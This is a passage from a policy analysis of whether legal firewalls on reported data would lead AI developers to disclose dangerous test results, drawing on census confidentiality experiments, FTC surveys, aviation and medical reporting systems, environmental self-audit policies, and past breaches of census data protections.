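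The difficulty goes beyond disclosure, because an investigation leaves behind documents and informed employees that make it easier for a regulator to catch the firm. In one of Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical examples, the regulator detects 30% of violations at firms that have investigated themselves and 15% at firms that have not. Suppose a violation does $3 million of harm. The regulator must set the fine at $10 million for the expected fine at a firm that has investigated to equal that harm. A firm that has not investigated then expects to pay only $1.5 million. A $20 million fine would raise that to $3 million, but the firm that investigated would then expect to pay $6 million, twice the harm it did.

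They propose fining firms less if they have investigated, whether or not they reported or fixed what they found. Regulators seldom know which firms have investigated, so the paper suggests using indirect signs. One proposal is to add a fine for harms that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had known about them. For AI, this would mean penalising a developer for missing a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed and that it could have fixed cheaply.

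Product-safety law raises the same problem. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that a duty to disclose gives consumers more of what firms know but leads firms to learn less, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. Society can end up worse off. A 2006 working-paper version adds that the difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure disappears under strict liability, because a firm that must pay for the harm its product causes, however careful it was, does not mind revealing what it knows.

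Shavell (1994), however, concludes in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* that people who may choose what to disclose before a sale have too strong an incentive to gather information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers, though buyers may need the freedom to stay silent. A later article, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if owners know more about their assets than buyers do even before investigating them. A developer probably resembles these owners, since it has trained the model and has some idea of what a test would show.

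A reporting duty would probably discourage AI testing for some dangers more than others. The skills that let a model attack software also let it find bugs for paying customers, so firms have a commercial reason to measure them. Firms have less commercial reason to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so fear of the results could matter more there. A wall lets a government demand results while limiting the harm that a bad result does to the firm, which gives the firm less reason to avoid testing.

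### What a wall cannot do

A wall gives a firm a better reason to report, but it does not help officials notice a missing result. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may disclose their milder violations so that they are inspected less and can keep the serious ones hidden. A wall would not expose this tactic, and if it made officials more trusting, it could help the tactic succeed.

A wall also cannot deter harm if enforcers have no other source of information. If they learned about poor security at AI companies only from walled reports, a careless company could report its carelessness every year without ever being penalized. Guerrero and Innes found some evidence of this danger in US states' environmental laws, where limited protections for self-audits tended to reduce toxic pollution but sweeping immunity increased it.

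Reporting would also suffer if there were no other sources. If information could surface only through the firm's own report, s would be zero and the firm would have no penalty for concealment to fear. In the model, it would then compare a benefit of 1 with costs of at least 2 and stay silent even behind a perfect wall. The census partly avoids this problem because the bureau knows which companies owe it a form and can follow up on missing ones. An AI office has no comparable list of the tests a developer has run.

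### Audits and fines compared

A government can also raise the expected penalty for staying silent, by using audits to increase s or fines to increase P. With the weak wall (q = 0.5), the developer will report only if the expected penalty is above 16. The government could reach that by raising the chance of discovery from 20% to more than 80%, or the penalty from 20 to more than 80.

The table shows how each policy affects the firm's decision to report a bad finding and the cost of having one. Concealing the finding costs the firm sP and reporting it costs qL + r − b, and the firm chooses whichever costs less.

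| Policy | Does the firm report? | Cost of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wall (q = 0.5) | No | 4 |
| Strong wall (q = 0.05) | Yes | 2.5 |
| Weak wall with heavy audits (s = 0.85) | Yes | 16 |
| Weak wall with heavy fines (P = 85) | Yes | 16 |
| No wall (q = 1), with L discounted to 2.5 | Yes | 3.5 |
| Strong wall, but no other source (s = 0) | No | 0 |

Heavy audits and heavy fines both lead the developer to report, but they also quadruple what it loses by having something to report, which gives it more reason not to test. The strong wall reduces that loss. Audits still have an advantage over both fines and walls, because an auditor may notice a missing result or find a danger that the developer never looked for. But auditors would struggle to reach an 85% chance of discovery with the black-box access that most outside testers get.

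Penalties can even reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of being caught rises. One possible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who discloses nothing. Fines paid to the government would not have that effect, so the result is mainly a reason not to rely on damages paid to an AI developer's customers or investors.

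Smaller changes may be enough when a government combines the instruments. With ten years of storage and a 2% yearly risk, the firm in the model stays silent, but it reports if the chance of discovery rises from 20% to 33% or the penalty rises from 20 to 33. A government unwilling to delete old reports could instead increase auditing moderately.

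## Do confidentiality promises change how people answer surveys?

Changing the wording of a confidentiality promise usually has little effect on how many people answer a survey. Asking a question that could get someone into trouble can have a larger effect, mostly among the people at risk. The best evidence for both findings comes from experiments that randomly assign households different letters or forms. In the reporting model's terms, these experiments test whether a promise lowers q, the respondent's estimate of the chance of a breach, and whether people with more to lose say less.

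### Changing the promise

In the late 1970s the Census Bureau sponsored a National Research Council experiment that told some households their answers would stay confidential "in perpetuity" and told others that other agencies might have access to them. *Risks of Access*, from the National Academies, describes this as the first experimental evidence that worries about confidentiality make people refuse government surveys. The households warned about sharing did have a lower response rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the *2010 Census Confidentiality Notification Experiment Report* (Hill, Rothhaas and colleagues, 2012).

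Singer (1978) varied the promise of confidentiality in interviews on sensitive subjects. People seldom skipped questions, but those promised absolute confidentiality were less likely than others to skip the most frequently skipped questions, all of which were about behaviour. Some of these differences were statistically significant. Hill and colleagues report that people skipped more questions when given a qualified promise that their answers would be confidential "except as required by law". Tax confidentiality is also a qualified promise, since it has a long list of exceptions.

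*Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the results of many such experiments. Stronger assurances did not improve response in general, but they produced a small, statistically significant improvement when the survey asked for sensitive information.

A strong promise of confidentiality can backfire on ordinary topics. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) describes three experiments by Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992) in which more elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part in a harmless survey. They apparently inferred from the assurances that difficult or embarrassing questions would follow. In a telephone survey by Frey (1986), a reminder about confidentiality made people more likely to withhold their income.

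Experiments with census forms have found that confidentiality assurances have almost no effect on response rates. Dillman, Singer and Clark (1996) sent forms to 30,000 households with one of two confidentiality assurances, and return rates did not differ significantly between them. Telling people that the law required them to respond did raise the return rate, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. *Undisclosed privacy* (Van der Haer and Meidert, 2014) likewise found no significant effect from emphasising privacy rights in a web survey.

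The 2010 census included a larger trial, with 54,386 housing units in three groups. The first group received the standard letter, which said the bureau would use answers only "for statistical purposes". The second received that letter plus a note that other agencies might give the bureau information about the household. The third received the note and a plainer promise that the bureau would use answers only "to produce statistics". The return rates were statistically indistinguishable, at 78.2%, 78.9% and 78.9%. The standard error of each difference was about half a point, so the trial could have missed an effect of a point or less. It also could not isolate the effect of the plainer promise, because no group received it without the note.

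These census trials compare one promise with another, since the same law protected every household. Many people also do not understand the promise or do not believe it. In the bureau's test interviews, respondents had trouble with the phrase "statistical purposes". In a 1995 survey that Mayer describes, only 9% of respondents believed that neither the public nor other government agencies could get identified census records. A new sentence in a cover letter is unlikely to change many people's beliefs. The trials therefore show that wording is a poor way to lower q, but they do not show what would happen if q actually fell.

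### Comparing people who trust the census with people who do not

Researchers have also asked people what they believe and checked whether they returned their forms, as Singer, Mathiowetz and Couper (1993) did for the 1990 census in *The Impact of Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns on Survey Participation*. The mail return rate was 78% among people least worried about privacy and confidentiality and 55% among those most worried.

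After the 2000 census, Gallup asked people whether officials used census data to identify illegal immigrants, to keep track of troublemakers, or against the people who had answered. Of the 478 respondents who believed none of these things, 86% had mailed back their form. The rate was 81% among those who believed one, 76% among those who believed two, and 74% among the 171 who believed all three.

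The National Academies report that such attitudes explained only 1.3% of the variance in returns in 1990, and about as much in 2000. Mayer gives about 3% for 1990. These small shares are compatible with a gap of 12 or 23 points, because most people in every group returned the form and most of the variation was among people with the same beliefs. Differences among the four groups in the 2000 survey account for about 1.4% of the variance. If everyone had returned the form at the rate of the least worried group, the overall rate would have been 86% instead of 81%. Hillygus and colleagues (2006) independently estimated that returns in 2000 would have been about 5% higher without public anxiety over privacy and intrusive questions.

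That calculation is valid only if the beliefs caused the behaviour, which a correlation cannot show. People who distrust the census may also dislike government in general or feel little civic duty, and might ignore the form even if they believed the promise. The 2000 interviews also took place after the census, so some people who had thrown the form away may have come up with a reason afterwards. Random assignment avoids both problems because it makes the groups alike on average before the researchers change anything.

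People's accounts of their own motives are not much better evidence. After a test census in 1986, 43% of nonrespondents said they would have responded if they had been certain of confidentiality. Yet in Los Angeles, one of the test sites, hearing messages about confidentiality did not raise response rates.

One experiment supports a causal link between privacy concerns and skipped questions. Hillygus and colleagues prompted some people to think about privacy, and those people skipped more questions on the long census form than a control group did. The prompt probably made existing fears more vivid, which is easier than removing them.

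### Asking a riskier question

Researchers can also keep the promise fixed and change the question. In *Predicting the Effect of Adding a Citizenship Question to the 2020 Census*, Brown, Heggeness and colleagues (2019) separate two reasons why a question may put people off. One is intrusiveness, which can offend anyone, whatever their answer would be. The other is the threat of disclosure, which depends on whether a truthful answer would put the person at risk. A firewall can reduce only the threat of disclosure.

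Ruggles and Magnuson (2023), in *It's None of Their Damn Business*, argue that intrusion has always been the main complaint about the census, and that promises of confidentiality have not worked because they do not address it. Of 230 articles on census privacy in four major newspapers, only five mentioned the risk of disclosure to someone outside government. This weakens the case for promising secrecy more than the case for restricting how government uses the data, since a few of the articles did raise the fear that other agencies, such as the tax authorities, would misuse it. Newspaper articles are also only indirect evidence of why households ignore the form.

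Asking for Social Security numbers probably triggers both reactions. In a 1992 experiment, the request cut the return rate by 3.4 percentage points and raised the share of forms with missing answers by 17 points. When the bureau made the request again in 2000, the return rate fell by 2.1 points in areas that the census covers well and by 2.7 points elsewhere.

A question about citizenship separates the two reactions better, because only some households have reason to fear answering it. In the summer of 2019 the U.S. Census Bureau sent test forms to 480,000 addresses and included the question on half of them. Its *2019 Census Test Report* gives a response rate of 51.5% with the question and 52.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Response was significantly lower with the question in some areas, including those where more than 4.9% of residents were noncitizens.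 The bureau's *2019 Census Test Preliminary Results* (2019) show no difference online and a small one by post (15.7% against 16.0%), where people can see every question before they start.

The bureau classified households by neighbourhood, which mixes people at risk with people who are not. In *Citizenship Question Effects on Household Survey Response*, Brown and Heggeness (2024) linked each address to government records of who lived there. They expected households where someone had an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) to be the most sensitive. The tax authorities issue ITINs to people who must pay tax but cannot get a Social Security number, many of whom have no clear legal status.

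| Household, according to government records | Response without the question | Response with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 52.0% | 51.5% | −0.5 |
| Everyone a US-born non-Hispanic white person | 70.4% | 69.7% | −0.7 |
| At least one US-born Hispanic person | 40.8% | 39.4% | −1.4 |
| At least one noncitizen | 42.3% | 40.7% | −1.5 |
| At least one ITIN holder | 27.5% | 24.4% | −3.1 |

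(The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.) When Brown and Heggeness analysed all the groups together, only households with an ITIN holder reacted significantly more than US-born white households. The ITIN households made up 2.4% of addresses, so their 3.1-point drop lowered the national rate by less than a tenth of a point.

Many people also started the form but gave less information than it asked for. The citizenship question raised the share of online respondents who quit partway through by 54%, though from a low level. In larger households, it led to a 36% increase in the average gap between the number of people respondents said lived there and the number they then described. Among online respondents from households with an ITIN holder, 1.6% quit at the citizenship question, compared with 0.14% of those from US-born white households.

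The test had several limits. The bureau sent no interviewers to households that did not respond, so it could not tell how the question would have affected the final count. A real census also comes with advertising, news coverage and perhaps campaigns against the question. The government dropped its plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census while the test was under way, which may have calmed some people. Others may already have decided to ignore the census form with or without the question. Most importantly, both forms carried the same legal protection, so the test shows how people react to a risky question when their answers are protected, but not how they would have reacted without that protection.

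Smaller studies found much larger effects. In a survey by Barreto (2018), 14.1% of Latinos willing to answer the census said they would refuse if it asked about citizenship. Kissam and colleagues (2019) found that undocumented immigrants would be 55 percentage points less likely to take part. Both studies asked respondents to predict their own behaviour a year or more ahead, which people do badly, and Kissam's survey concentrated on Mexican immigrants.

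*Sensitive Questions, Spillover Effects, and Asking about Citizenship on the US Census* (Baum, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that is harder to dismiss because it recorded what people did. Among 9,035 respondents, those who saw a citizenship question skipped significantly more questions and were less likely to report that members of their household were Hispanic. The census test showed a similar pattern. On forms that asked about citizenship, 11.4% of the people listed were identified as Hispanic, compared with 12.0% on the other forms. Brown and Heggeness think respondents were leaving people out rather than describing them differently.

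None of these experiments collected data after 2019, so they predate the immigration authorities' recent efforts to obtain tax records, which may have changed how people judge a government promise.

### What carries over to companies

The results on wording probably apply least to AI developers. A household glances at a cover letter, but a company can pay a lawyer to read the statute and ask which laws an exception like "except as required by law" covers. A long, detailed promise is also less likely to alarm an AI developer, which already knows that its test results are sensitive.

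The difference between sensitive and ordinary questions should carry over to AI companies, and may well be larger for them because they have more at stake. The households that reacted most to the citizenship question were a small group with a great deal to lose, and their reaction was hidden in the national average. An AI office could miss a similar problem if it judged a reporting system by the share of reports that arrived on time, since nearly all of them might arrive even if the one about the most dangerous model left out its worst result.

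Omissions of that kind are likely because a legal duty makes it risky for a company to send nothing. Dillman and colleagues found that telling people response was mandatory raised the number of completed census forms returned, but a completed form can still contain false answers. Brown and Heggeness could detect that a respondent had left someone out of even the household count only because they had separate government records to compare with the form.

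Companies also deal with the same agency repeatedly. A household fills in the census once every ten years and almost never learns what happened to its answers, but a developer that reports on each new model can see whether its last report led to an investigation and can hear from competitors about theirs. If the agency keeps its promise, that experience could lower q far more than a letter does, though a single breach could raise q just as quickly for every developer at once.

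## Do firms disclose more when their reports cannot be used against them?

Governments have rarely tested a data firewall on companies the way the Census Bureau tested its letters on households. They usually introduce one together with lower penalties, anonymity or a legal duty to report, so it is hard to tell which measure changed the firms' behaviour. The evidence suggests that protection brings in more reports, many of them about minor matters, and that people distrust an enforcement agency even when the law limits what it can do with their answers.

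### A survey run by an antitrust enforcer

In August 1975 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law, ordered 450 of the largest US manufacturers to report their revenues, costs, profits and assets for the previous year. Companies already published such figures for their whole business. The FTC's Line of Business survey required them to divide the figures among about 260 standard categories, so that the commission could compare profits by industry. According to *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation* (1978), a ruling on the survey by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, the commission wanted to find industries with unusually high or low profits and use those findings to choose targets for antitrust investigations.

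Congress restricted the use of individual companies' reports by attaching a condition to the commission's budget for fiscal years 1975 to 1977. *Aluminum Co. of America v. FTC* (1984), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, reproduces the condition. The commission could not use the money to pay the salary of any employee or commissioner who used a company's report for anything but statistics, published it in identifiable form, or showed it to anyone except the commission's sworn staff. Investigators who wanted a company's figures for a case had to obtain them by the usual means.

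The wording closely follows census law, but it protected companies less than the same wording would have at the Census Bureau, because the commission also wanted to use the industry totals for enforcement. A company's honest answers could help produce a total showing that its industry was very profitable, and that total could make the company a target.

Of the companies, 180, or 40%, asked the commission to cancel the orders. The commission was also running another survey, the Corporate Patterns Report, which asked about 1,100 companies for the value of the goods they had shipped in 1972. The budget condition did not cover that survey, and the commission planned to use the answers in antitrust enforcement. About 35% of those companies objected. The use limit evidently did not overcome companies' opposition, but the comparison is rough because the Line of Business survey required more work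 and more sensitive figures. It might have met even more opposition without the limit.

Companies complained about the cost of the special accounting and the risk of leaks. F. M. Scherer, a former director of the commission's Bureau of Economics who supported the survey, heard privately from friends in business that the cost was modest. He thought companies really feared that the commission would use the data to sue them. The American Antitrust Institute's *FTC Bureau of Economics History* (2018) suggests that this fear had some basis. The commission's 1972 annual report had discussed choosing cases as a goal of the survey, and a project to use the data that way lasted into the early 1980s. Also in 1972, the commission published most of the company data from a similar 1950 survey, even though it had collected the data under confidentiality restrictions.

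In 1978, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the companies, holding that the commission could demand the reports under its investigative powers. It called the companies' worries about confidentiality premature because the commission's own rules limited the data to statistical reports, and the court presumed that the commission would obey those rules.

Nine of the companies were defendants in commission cases against oil companies and cereal makers, and they feared that the commission's prosecutors would see their answers. In June 1978 the commission had ruled that its prosecutors could see documents the commission had properly obtained for other purposes, without notifying the defendant or asking the judge. The court said that possible misuse was no reason to withhold the data and told the companies to raise the issue in those cases, so they had to hand over the information before learning how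 well the firewall would protect them.

The companies also argued that they had already given the Census Bureau some of the same figures. The court replied that census law protected the company's copy of the form, and that an enforcer could ask an identical question as long as it did not demand an identical answer. This distinction mattered because the bureau encouraged companies to use estimates and to let junior staff reply without clearance from lawyers. Some companies swore that their census answers were not reliable enough to certify as true to the commission. They had a motive to say so, because they were trying to avoid a survey, but the claim is consistent with the bureau's advice. A firewall may produce quicker and franker answers that are less carefully checked. An AI office might accept that in an early warning and ask for a more careful account later.

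The budget condition expired in September 1977, and Congress did not renew it. The commission's own rules still covered the earlier reports, but it did not finish rules for the 1977 figures until 1980, and it let companies delay filing those figures until then. Part of the commission's promise, which some companies had doubted, had lapsed by the time Congress wrote the limit into permanent law in May 1980.

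Four large manufacturers, including General Motors, later sued to stop outside researchers from seeing their reports. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled against them in 1984, remarking that they had cited no case of abuse by a researcher. By then the commission had already ended the survey, having suspended new collection in 1981 and voted to end it in April 1984. James Miller, who chaired the commission in the early 1980s, said afterwards that the survey had influential opponents in Congress, urged on by a lawyer for the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies.

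All companies in the survey were legally required to answer and reported under the same rules, so the episode cannot show whether limiting the use of their answers made them more truthful. It does show that, even with that limit, many companies did not accept a survey run by an agency that could also prosecute them.

### Moving a survey to the Census Bureau

The commission also ran the Quarterly Financial Report, which collects income statements and balance sheets from companies and is used in estimates of national income. *Public Law 97-454* (1983) transferred the program, with its staff and records, to the Commerce Department and placed it under the census title of the U.S. Code. Section 9 of that title then protected the company reports, though Anderson and Seltzer document that regulators had sometimes obtained census returns too.

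The transfer could have been an unusually good test of whether a firewall changes what companies report. The law required the department to keep collecting the same kind of figures in the same way, so the main change for companies was that the collector could no longer bring an antitrust case against them. A researcher could have checked whether companies responded sooner, left fewer blanks or reported different profits. But when Congress asked for a report on the transfer within two years, it asked about the burden on companies, the uses of the figures and any technical problems, not about accuracy. The American Antitrust Institute treats the move mainly as a way to save money by using an agency that specialised in data collection. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Financial Report* shows that the survey has survived, but this is little evidence of candor, because the survey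 had also lasted for decades at the commission.

### Aviation: a collector that cannot punish

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

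The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which punishes pilots who break its rules, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier study of near-collisions, in which they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the collection of reports. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, and NASA received more than 5,000.

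This before-and-after comparison is probably the best evidence that it matters who collects the reports. But it does not isolate the effect of the firewall, because the FAA had also promised anonymity and immunity to win over the aviation organisations, which then urged their members to report.

The system gives pilots three kinds of protection, including confidentiality and a restriction on use. To keep reports confidential, NASA stamps and returns the detachable strip bearing the reporter's name, and its analysts delete other details that might identify anyone. A regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports "(or information derived therefrom)" in any enforcement action. That phrase rules out derivative use, but the FAA can still act on what it learns from another source, such as a controller who saw the incident.

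The programme protects reports of near misses, but not reports of accidents or criminal offences. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA forwards those reports with names attached. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

A limited form of immunity completes the package. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

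- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The immunity originally protected everyone involved in an incident if anyone reported it in time. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, saying that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA had completed 324. Bond also complained that at least one airline had told its pilots to file a report whenever they thought they had come close to a violation. The chairman of a House subcommittee replied that about 28% of the lost cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. The FAA eventually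 limited the immunity to the person who reports and kept the anonymity, as Eisenbraun describes.

Pilots' and controllers' leaders had predicted that people would stop reporting if they lost immunity. After the compromise narrowed the immunity, reports eventually reached 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and NASA now receives more than 10,000 in most months. The narrower immunity was evidently enough to keep reports coming. But there was no comparison group, and growth in air traffic would probably have increased the number anyway.

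### Why a large number of reports does not prove completeness

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports, but nobody knows how many hazards went unreported, so nobody can tell what share are reported. Some pilots report mainly to protect themselves from a penalty. Organisations can also send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, which raises the total without disclosing anything new. Participation also varies by occupation. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots and 266 from air traffic controllers, who have their own programme.

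A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. A voluntary reporting programme for air-charter companies, run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, but that people may also have been reporting less.

After President Reagan's government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA often cited a declining number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe. The agency was wrong to rely on that number. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that the agency had never entered in its database. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the FAA raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, so the original figure for 1984 had included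 only about half of the reports.

Pilots had sent these reports directly to the FAA, and the agency lost track of them. Inspectors had to investigate a report before it entered the database, and some reports never reached headquarters. A firewall makes people more willing to send information, but an AI office could still mislead itself if it counted only the reports its staff had time to examine.

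NASA can usually leave the pilot's name out of an aviation report because other pilots will meet the same hazard, such as a slippery runway or a confusing chart. In 1976 the aviation organisations even had references to individual airlines and aircraft makes and models removed from the database. But an AI office that deleted the developer and the model from a report would often have nothing left to act on. Most aviation reports also come from individuals worried about their own licences, so they are better evidence about employees who find a problem than about companies deciding whether to disclose it.

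### Medicine: a privilege without a penalty discount

Hospitals report as organisations, and US law protects some of their reports from lawsuits. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a privilege for information that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses reports of medical errors from many hospitals. A patient suing for malpractice generally cannot obtain the report or use it as evidence, though the patient's medical record remains available. Reporting is voluntary, and the act does not reduce the penalty for a mistake, so the effect of this protection is easier to separate from the effect of leniency than it is in aviation.

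The health department's inspector general found in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organization. But a hospital that takes part may still report few of its errors.

An earlier report by the inspector general, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), used medical records to identify harm to Medicare patients, then checked whether hospital staff had reported it internally. Staff had not reported 86% of the events. Most of the unreported events were ones that staff did not think they were supposed to report, so fear of lawsuits was probably not the main reason. The patients had left hospital in October 2008, shortly before the detailed rules for the 2005 act took effect, so the study provides a baseline but cannot show whether the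 privilege worked. Inspectors could apply the same method to AI by comparing a developer's reports with its internal test logs.

State courts have since narrowed the privilege. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* that the privilege did not cover information in incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. The Florida Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2017 in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*, after a hospital tried to withhold records that the state constitution let patients see. These rulings prevent hospitals from hiding required records by sending them to a protected recipient. They also mean that a hospital writing a report cannot always be sure the privilege will cover it. An AI developer could face the same uncertainty if one law protected its test results and another required it to keep or publish them.

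### Cybersecurity: protection for those who report on time

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to send the government technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address an intruder used. Federal, state and local governments may not use this information to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them, although it can inform new security rules. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the use restriction from that of the liability protection.

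Information sharing fell despite the legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped sharing. The law did not change during that period, so something else must explain the fall. These indicators also describe the attacker more than the victim's mistakes, so companies have less to fear from sharing them. Congress wrote the law to expire after ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress temporarily revived it that November.

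The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run essential services to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. Governments may not use information obtained solely from a report to regulate or punish the company that filed it, with an exception for regulators that accept the same report under their own rules. Litigants cannot use the report as evidence. But if a company stays silent and the government has to subpoena the information, officials may pass it to regulators and prosecutors.

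In the reporting model, this design lowers q for companies that report and raises the penalty for those that do not. It is probably the closest of these programmes to what an AI office would need, because the government learns which company suffered the attack. There is little evidence yet on whether it works, because the duty to report begins only when a final regulation takes effect. The responsible agency proposed a regulation in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to complete it.

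### Environmental violations: what companies chose to disclose

Researchers have studied company disclosure most closely in environmental law, where they can compare facilities that disclosed violations with facilities that did not. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces fines for self-reported violations, but the agency can still read and use the reports. Some state laws go further and make internal environmental audits privileged or give companies immunity for violations they disclose.

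*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose under the federal policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Facilities also disclosed more in states that gave them immunity for the violations they reported. States that chose to grant immunity may differ in other ways, and immunity removes the penalty as well as restricting how the report can be used. Still, the study suggests that protection and enforcement both encourage disclosure, as the reporting model predicts.

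In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities also benefited from disclosing violations because they were less likely to be inspected later. Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned that companies might disclose minor violations to avoid inspections. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found the same drop in inspections, but it also found that the companies that disclosed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The regulators' trust therefore seems to have been justified on average, although some companies may still have used disclosure to avoid scrutiny.

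Most of the disclosed violations were minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared them with violations the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more often failures to file reports or keep records, and less often pollution itself. The policy's exclusion for serious harm explains part of this. Companies also had more to lose by admitting to serious violations, and a discount on fines does not protect them from lawsuits or clean-up costs. An AI office that offered similar terms could expect many reports of minor paperwork violations and would need another way to learn about the most dangerous models.

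## How have walls around census and business data been breached?

When American officials have breached statistical confidentiality, they have usually acted legally, or could plausibly claim to have done so. Congress had suspended the protection, another statute overrode it, or the data was held somewhere the protection did not cover. Criminal penalties do little to prevent such breaches, because they punish staff only for disclosures that the law forbids. A company estimating q, the chance of a breach, therefore has to consider future laws and attorneys general as well as dishonest staff.

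Much of this history comes from the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer, who reconstructed it from government archives. Agencies kept uneven records of who had requested which data, so the known cases are a minimum. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, the former census director Kincannon (2009) found their history compelling but objected that they treated disorganised records as a sign of conspiracy.

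| How the wall failed | Case | What officials obtained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law covered the data | Draft enforcement, First World War | Personal details of several hundred young men | 1929 census law |
| An emergency law suspended the wall | Second War Powers Act, 1942 | Names of 79 Japanese Americans; company returns | The provision lapsed in 1947 |
| Another law allowed sharing | Bureau of Mines, 1957–58; Energy Information Administration, 1991 | Oil companies' returns in the first case; no documented transfer in the second | CIPSEA, 2002 |
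| Copies sat outside the wall | St. Regis, 1961 | A court order for the company's own copies | 1962 amendment |
| Congress wrote an exception | PATRIOT Act, section 508, 2001 | Power to seek court orders for education data | None; Congress re-enacted it in 2002 |
| Lawful tables pointed to a group | Japanese Americans, 1942; Arab Americans, 2003 | Counts for small areas | An apology in 2000 for the wartime tables |

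### Data that no law protected

The 1909 census law protected manufacturers but not individuals. President Taft tried to fill the gap with a proclamation assuring the public that the 1910 census had nothing to do with army service and that answering could not harm anyone. During the First World War, Wilson administration officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law. They used the 1910 answers to investigate and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft, and the Census Bureau gave personal information about several hundred young men to courts, draft boards and the Justice Department.

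The practice continued after the war. In 1922 the census director, William Steuart, admitted in a letter that the bureau regularly told the tax authorities the ages of children, to help them enforce a tax on businesses that used child labour. Steuart disliked the arrangement but had no statute to cite against it.

Congress passed a census confidentiality law in 1929. The following year, the Women's Bureau of the Labor Department asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women living in Rochester, New York. Anderson and Seltzer recount that the Census Bureau refused and the attorney general upheld the refusal. The Women's Bureau had a much gentler purpose than the draft boards, but by then the answer depended on the law, not on the worthiness of the request.

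### An emergency law

In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies drafted an amendment that would have opened individual census records to them. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover explained that the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused requests for information about people under investigation. Census director William Lane Austin fought the proposal, and the Roosevelt administration dropped it in early 1940, partly because it might have reduced response to that year's census.

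The administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over, the new director, J. C. Capt, began working to weaken the law that Austin had defended. A bill to let defence agencies use census reports passed the Senate that August but stalled in a suspicious House committee. After Pearl Harbor, Capt asked for an executive order instead but did not get one. The budget director then refused to put the repeal in the administration's war powers bill, so Capt arranged for it to reach the House Judiciary Committee as an amendment. The repeal became law in late March 1942. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, stress that the bureau's own leadership led the campaign for it.

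The new provision let the secretary of commerce give any record the department held to any federal agency that asked in writing "for use in connection with the conduct of the war". It applied to existing records, so people who had answered the 1940 census under a promise of secrecy lost that protection two years later.

Officials used census data against Japanese Americans in two ways, only one of which required the repeal. The bureau gave the Army tables counting the people of Japanese ancestry in each city block or small district, which helped the Army remove them from the West Coast. The 1929 law allowed these tables because they named nobody. On March 21, before the repeal took effect, Capt told the bureau's statistician working with the Army by telegram not to let "old Bureau habits" hamper him.

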